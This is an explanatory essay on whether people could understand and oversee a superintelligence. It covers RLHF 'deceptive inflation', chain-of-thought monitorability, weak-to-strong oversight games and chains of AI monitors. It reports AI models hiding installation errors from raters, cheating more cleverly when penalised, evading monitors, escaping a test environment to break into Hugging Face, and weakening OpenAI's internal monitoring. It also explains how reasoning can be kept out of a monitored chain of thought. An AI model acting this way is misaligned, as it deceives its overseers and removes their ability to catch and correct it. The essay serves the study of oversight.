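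A certified proof can differ from its written explanation. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had both a paper and a computer-checked proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Readers who mastered the paper would therefore have understood a different argument from the one the computer checked.

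It is too early to count any of this as evidence of cognitive closure. The manuscripts had been public for less than two months by the end of November, and mathematicians often need years to absorb a difficult proof by a human. Familiarity has already made one AI result look less strange. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier proof by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

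That is less reassuring about superintelligence than it may seem, because language models learn from human writing and can be expected to use human ideas in their proofs. Even so, their style of reasoning already differs somewhat from people's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared how human and AI proofs of the same classical propositions build on earlier ones. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and AI was more likely to diverge from people on propositions with more complex proofs. A proof can take an unfamiliar route and still be easy to follow. But if AI proofs continued to diverge as they grew more complex, far beyond present mathematics, people would recognize less and less of the reasoning in them.

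### Ted Chiang's human scientists

Ted Chiang's short story "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to it. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, make all the discoveries and share them through a direct digital link to the brain, which ordinary people can't use. The human journals print simplified accounts of these discoveries.

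Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some study what the metahumans have published, and others take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work, with no hope of building a rival product. The editorial argues that this work is worthwhile and points out that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

Everyone in the story can easily detect the metahumans and recognize that they are more intelligent. But people can now understand only some of the metahumans' results, usually late and in simplified form, and they know that much else is going on. The story is compatible with either side of the philosophical dispute, because the scientists might lack the necessary concepts or might only lack the time to keep up with the metahumans.

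Mathematics in 2026 resembles the story in some ways. After OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast algorithms can be, a group of experts took on verifying and explaining it. Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops on understanding major results from AI. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejects the claim that the October release advanced mathematics at all, and wants a science that "centers human understanding".

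But mathematicians still do more than interpret. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) is a mathematician's rewrite of a proof by GPT-6 Astra, made so that people could follow it more easily. He had also supplied a bound that was essential for working out what the theorem should say. Astra had not come up with the bound when he asked for one, but could prove it once he stated it.

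The machines will also answer questions, whereas Chiang's metahumans mostly leave ordinary people to work things out. When Moshkovitz got stuck on the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra for the properties of its central construction, and Astra pieced them together from claims scattered across the paper.

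## What each assumption means for human oversight

When Moshkovitz asked Astra about the Unique Games paper, she was relying on one AI model to explain the work of another. People overseeing a superintelligence might have to learn most of what they know about it this way. To oversee a system, people have to find out what it is doing and step in when it does something wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

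What people can observe determines what they can base oversight on:

| What people can observe | What oversight can rest on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Choices made beforehand, such as the system's aims and the limits on its hardware | Nobody can correct a mistake, or learn that there was one |
| Effects only | Ratings of results, investigations of incidents, power and chip records | Results can look better than they are, and harm can come before anyone reacts |
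| Reasoning and internals | Monitors that read what the system writes and computes before it acts | The written reasoning may leave things out, and people may not understand the internals |
| Only what other AIs report | Tests of the reporting systems, and comparisons between their reports | The reporting systems may be too weak, share blind spots or mislead people |

Overseers would have no evidence to work from if a superintelligence were too strange to observe or hid perfectly, but they would at least see its effects if it were impossible to miss. Developers can currently read much of what their models write while reasoning, and some of what happens inside them, but they increasingly delegate this reading to other AI systems.

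### If people will observe nothing

People who expected to lose sight of a system would have to set up safeguards beforehand. They could choose its aims, limit its hardware, or build it to shut down after a fixed time unless someone renewed its permission to run. These safeguards work without anyone watching the system, although people would have no basis for deciding whether to renew permission.

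If people couldn't observe a superintelligence, they couldn't fix a mistake in its safeguards later. Suppose a safeguard has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and people who can watch the system would repair nine out of ten such flaws in time. The chance that a flaw does harm is then 1%, but it rises to 10% if they can't watch. To be equally safe without observation, the safeguard would need to have only a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw from the start.

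In the 1998 debate, Bostrom pointed out that radical unknowability would undermine even this kind of preparation. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody can anticipate how today's choices will affect it. People would then have no reason to try to make it go well, or to choose one design for a superintelligence over another.

Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal from a superintelligence's values, and he was not recommending that they give up. He called the courses that different values would set for the world "tracks".

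His point does not apply to a system that people can't observe but do know something about. A person who posts a letter can't watch it travel, but still has a good reason to address it correctly. Similarly, people who never expected to observe a superintelligence could have good reasons to shape it, as long as they had learned from earlier systems how a design affects behaviour. But those lessons might not carry over to a much more capable mind.

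Even if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they could still decide whether to delay it. They know what life before a singularity is like, and a delay would give them more of it. They would have no idea whether the delay made the later world better or worse.

### If people see only part of what happened

People can try to oversee a system without understanding it by judging its results. AI companies already do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. But the raters often see only part of what the model did, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what can go wrong as a result.

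In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The numbers here are simplified. The assistant can skip the installation, try it and show any errors, or try it and hide any errors. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure the user knows about is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because nobody repairs it. Skipping is worth 0.

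A successful installation leaves the same message in the log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the log is silent, the assistant either skipped the job or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid a failure. Silence then looks worth $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$ point. On average, the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | True value | How it looks to the rater |
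|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Try it and show errors | $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 1$ | 1 |
| Try it and hide errors | $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 0.5$ | $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 2.5$ |

The ratings train the assistant to hide errors because hiding them looks best to the rater, even though showing them is best. This can happen without any prior wish to deceive. Showing errors would look better only if the rater were more than 80% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

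Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem, which they call "overjustification". Suppose an installer reports only errors, so a quiet log can mean success. A successful job is worth 6 points, or 5 if the rater has to read a long log proving it. A rater who puts only a 30% chance on success after seeing a quiet log will value the job at 1.8 points. The long log looks better to the rater, even though the user would be better off without it.

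They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training picks a policy (a way of behaving) that looks best but is not best. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks. The difference between them consists of the rater's average overestimates, $\bar E^{+}$, and underestimates, $\bar E^{-}$:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

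The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is actually best, assuming that neither is best on both measures. Its $\bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$ must therefore be larger. Either its overestimates are larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimates are smaller in exchange for lower true value, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

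One remedy is to account for what the rater could see during training. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, Lang and colleagues found that this remedy produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors. The ratings therefore gave only an average of the values of the two cases.

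*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the remedy further. It represents what a rater believes the AI did as a list of features, each with a strength, and treats the rating as a judgment of that believed behaviour rather than the actual behaviour. The work is theoretical, and the method needs a good model of the rater's beliefs. If a superintelligence did something its raters had never imagined, their ratings would not show whether they would have liked it.

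Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, thinks related problems are already serious. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### Power and chips

Some effects are much harder to fake than a log. Large computers need electricity and specialized chips, which inspectors can measure and count without understanding the computation. This could help countries or companies verify an agreement not to train AI systems above a certain size.

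Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than $10^{27}$ operations, and one chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. A run at the limit takes $10^{12}$ chip-seconds, so finishing it in 100 days would take about 116,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 170 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice.

Inspectors could also keep a register of all such chips. If there were 10 million and somebody had secretly moved 116,000, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing, without needing to know where the missing chips had gone or why.

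The method works less well if the run is slower or training methods improve. Someone who took 1,000 days over the same run would need 11,600 chips and 17 megawatts, and the same inspection would have a 29% chance of finding one missing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after four years the original 100-day run would need about 1,400 chips and 2 megawatts, and the inspectors' chance would fall to about 4%. They could check more chips, but they would also have to keep lowering the limit.

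An operator could also break the agreement using chips that were in their registered locations. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and they could learn little about that from total power use.

Power and chip records are most useful for preventing or delaying a superintelligence, as long as building one still takes a lot of hardware. They have the major advantage of not depending on an AI system's honesty. But they would be a poor way to supervise a superintelligence that already existed and could run on a few machines.

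### If people can read its reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several institutes, gives two reasons why reading it can help human oversight. A model may need to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, and it may tend to do so even on easier tasks that don't require it.

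Models need to write out long reasoning because of the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. Each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word), information passes up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning. A task with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would take ten passes, so the model would have to write down its progress between them.

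People may not understand a model's chain of thought, and it may leave out something important. Korbak and colleagues expect that people can read it by default, because models learn to use language from human writing. But they accept that a model could keep the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text, and that some harmful acts may need little reasoning. A chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is therefore weak evidence of safety on tasks that the model could do without one.

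They also warned that monitorability was fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers might let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Training that reasoning to look good might make it less honest, and new designs might let models reason without writing. They advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release.

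It is hard to measure how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades are easy to produce, but they don't account for a model that writes differently when it is concealing something.

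In March 2026 the evidence looked encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on tests of whether models could alter their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning. Success rates for 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

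Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's official documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

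OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

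The same overview describes Astra as better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This figure is hard to interpret by itself because monitors flag only the misbehaviour they detect. Suppose they flagged 80 cases for Sol and 40 for Astra. If they detected 80% of cases for both models, Sol had 100 cases and Astra had 50. If they detected 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, both had 100. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authorized tasks.

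Part of the concern was about Astra's design, in which a block of layers loops, processing its own output several times before the model writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*). If the 100-layer network in the earlier example could run all its layers ten times in a row, it could do the whole 1,000-step task without writing anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

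Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder regardless of the architecture.

An OpenAI study from two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), supports both concerns. Pachocki reports that models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

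Both measures are indirect. Inc. Russia notes that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It adds that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which companies would have to pay for.

Developers might be able to prevent some of the decline. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that models become harder to monitor when their training rewards the wrong thing, and reports some progress in reducing the problem.

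By December the British government's testers had seen similar trends. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In a personal comment on an earlier AISI report, Taylor called current oversight "pretty decent", because people can usually catch models that misbehave deliberately, but he thought this might be the easy period. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes a more pessimistic prediction, that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

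People have good reason to read the chain of thought while it is informative. Kahn reports that it helped investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But a superintelligence could presumably do far more than Astra can without writing out its reasoning, so people should not count on this method to observe one.

### If people can read its internals

Even when a model writes nothing down, it computes its answer in its activations, and overseers can examine those. They can use a probe, a small program that learns to recognize a pattern in the activations from examples where people already know what the model was doing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says that OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Probes can work even when the written reasoning leaves something out, but people have to know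 what pattern to look for and have examples of it.

Researchers can sometimes go further and work out a network's whole method. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating, a method nobody had taught it. Park emphasizes that they could decode the network only because they already knew the mathematics it used.

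That is encouraging if a superintelligence thinks with ideas that people have, or could learn, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. If it uses concepts they lack, people might record every activation and still not recognize its plan. They might learn which patterns tend to come before harmful actions, as a doctor can use a symptom to predict a disease without knowing what causes it. But they would need to have observed such actions before, and the patterns might change as the system learned.

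### Weaker overseers of stronger systems

People don't have time to read everything AI systems write, so they use AI to do most of the reading. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. If nobody yet trusts the most capable system, a weaker one has to oversee it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with four games between language models. In each, a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini":

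- *Mafia*: five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them.
- *Debate*: a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and tries to pick the right one.
- *Backdoor Code*: an auditor looks for a flaw that another model has deliberately hidden in a program.
- *Wargames*: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates.

The team measured skill with Elo ratings, as chess players do. A Guard rated $G$ should beat a Houdini rated $H$ with probability

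$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how skill at each game depends on a model's general ability. It predicts that if the Houdini, the model trying to evade oversight, were 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

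These percentages are already the best that Engels and colleagues could get by dividing the task into steps, in which a trusted system would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose the system to be overseen is 400 points ahead of the best trusted system, but the game gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In a single step, the overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. With two 200-point steps, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. Four steps lower the overall success rate to 80%, because there are more chances to fail.

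If the game instead favours the overseen system by 100 points, oversight in one step succeeds 5% of the time and oversight in two steps succeeds 2% of the time. Dividing the gap into steps therefore does not replace the need for a task in which catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it.

The games are simplified, and the models deceived mostly because they were instructed to. A model that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as Houdini mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The percentages show that having an AI overseer is not enough, but they don't estimate the odds of controlling a real superintelligence.

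*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method combines the judgements of several weaker overseers into a penalty on a stronger agent's actions, and adjusts how cautious the system is as results come in. The target was a violation rate of at most 10%, and the actual rate was 9.7% on coding tasks and 10.9% in text-based games that involve moral choices.

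A 10% violation rate would be far too high if violations could be catastrophic, and setting a lower target means blocking more of the useful actions. The guarantee also depends on people detecting each violation, although it still holds with limited errors and delays. If half of all violations went unnoticed, the method would keep the detected rate near 10%, but the true rate could be about 20%. The method therefore helps weak overseers control a strong system whose harmful effects they can recognize, but it doesn't help them discover harm they would otherwise miss.

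Park suggests that when an AI system makes an important recommendation, it should have to state the claims that matter most in a formal language and prove them. Much weaker overseers could then check the proofs with a simple program, as they can with Lean. Park accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. In one attempt to formalize an AI's proof, the software filled a gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Many decisions also depend on facts about the world that nobody can prove.

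### Chains of AI overseers

Suppose people oversee one AI, which oversees a stronger one, and so on through ten links. If each link works 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain works with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

For the chain to be 95% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

If the failures are not independent, the chain could be more or less reliable. If all ten links fail in the same 5% of cases, the chain works 95% of the time. If no two ever fail together, their failures add up and it works only half the time. Nobody knows where a real chain would fall between these extremes. Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk builds up. If each new generation of AI brought a 5% chance of permanently losing control, the chance that people were still in control would fall to about half after 13 or 14 generations.

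Overseers can also back each other up, so that only one of them has to catch a problem. Three monitors that each miss 5% of problems would together miss about 1 in 8,000 if their errors were independent. But if they share blind spots and always miss the same 2% of problems, together they will miss at least 2%, however many similar monitors people add.

Different models may share blind spots because they often learn from similar data. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that an agent's blind spots can end up in the code and tests that people later use to check its work. Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they tend to accept the agent's own account of what it did. According to the article, people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week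 from the monitoring of coding agents.

OpenAI has built a different kind of chain of overseers. According to Business Today, probes look for suspicious activations, reviewer models read the reasoning and actions, investigative agents examine whole transcripts, and people respond to alerts. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

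That test used an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This incident is better evidence because it happened during real use.

But the overseen systems can sometimes affect their overseers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two agents weakened parts of OpenAI's monitoring during routine coding work in October. A chain of oversight is much safer if the monitored systems cannot change the systems that monitor them.

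### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Companies may miss flaws in their own oversight, or have reasons not to publicize them. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

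ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the four firms may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

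An earlier trial suggests that this kind of access is useful. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR found several vulnerabilities in October and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. In June, Help Net Security had reported OpenAI's own figure of about 99.9% for its internal coding traffic. The two figures may cover different activity, but a monitor that caught 95% of the problems in the traffic it covered would catch only 71% to 89% of all problems if it covered 75% to 94% of the traffic. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

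In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the November agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators lack employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

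Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but they have the same mental limits as its staff. If a superintelligence could fool everyone at OpenAI, it could probably fool six outside evaluators too. They would be more useful earlier, while people could still understand the systems and decide whether to build stronger ones.

One way to organize such decisions is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to state its assumptions so others can challenge them. Pachocki calls monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a strong case based on monitoring would need tests of what models can do without writing their reasoning down. It would also need either models that keep writing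 in a form people can monitor or another model that could translate their reasoning.

No single source of evidence is likely to be enough. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, partly because models can recognize tests. But evidence from different sources can rest on the same assumption. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out attempts to do so, that models have not made such attempts while being used inside OpenAI, and that people could detect the reasoning behind them.

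If people could not detect that reasoning, a record of no known attempts would be much less reassuring. Suppose a model had made three attempts. Monitors with a 90% chance of catching each attempt would miss all three only 0.1% of the time, but monitors with a 30% chance would miss all three 34% of the time.
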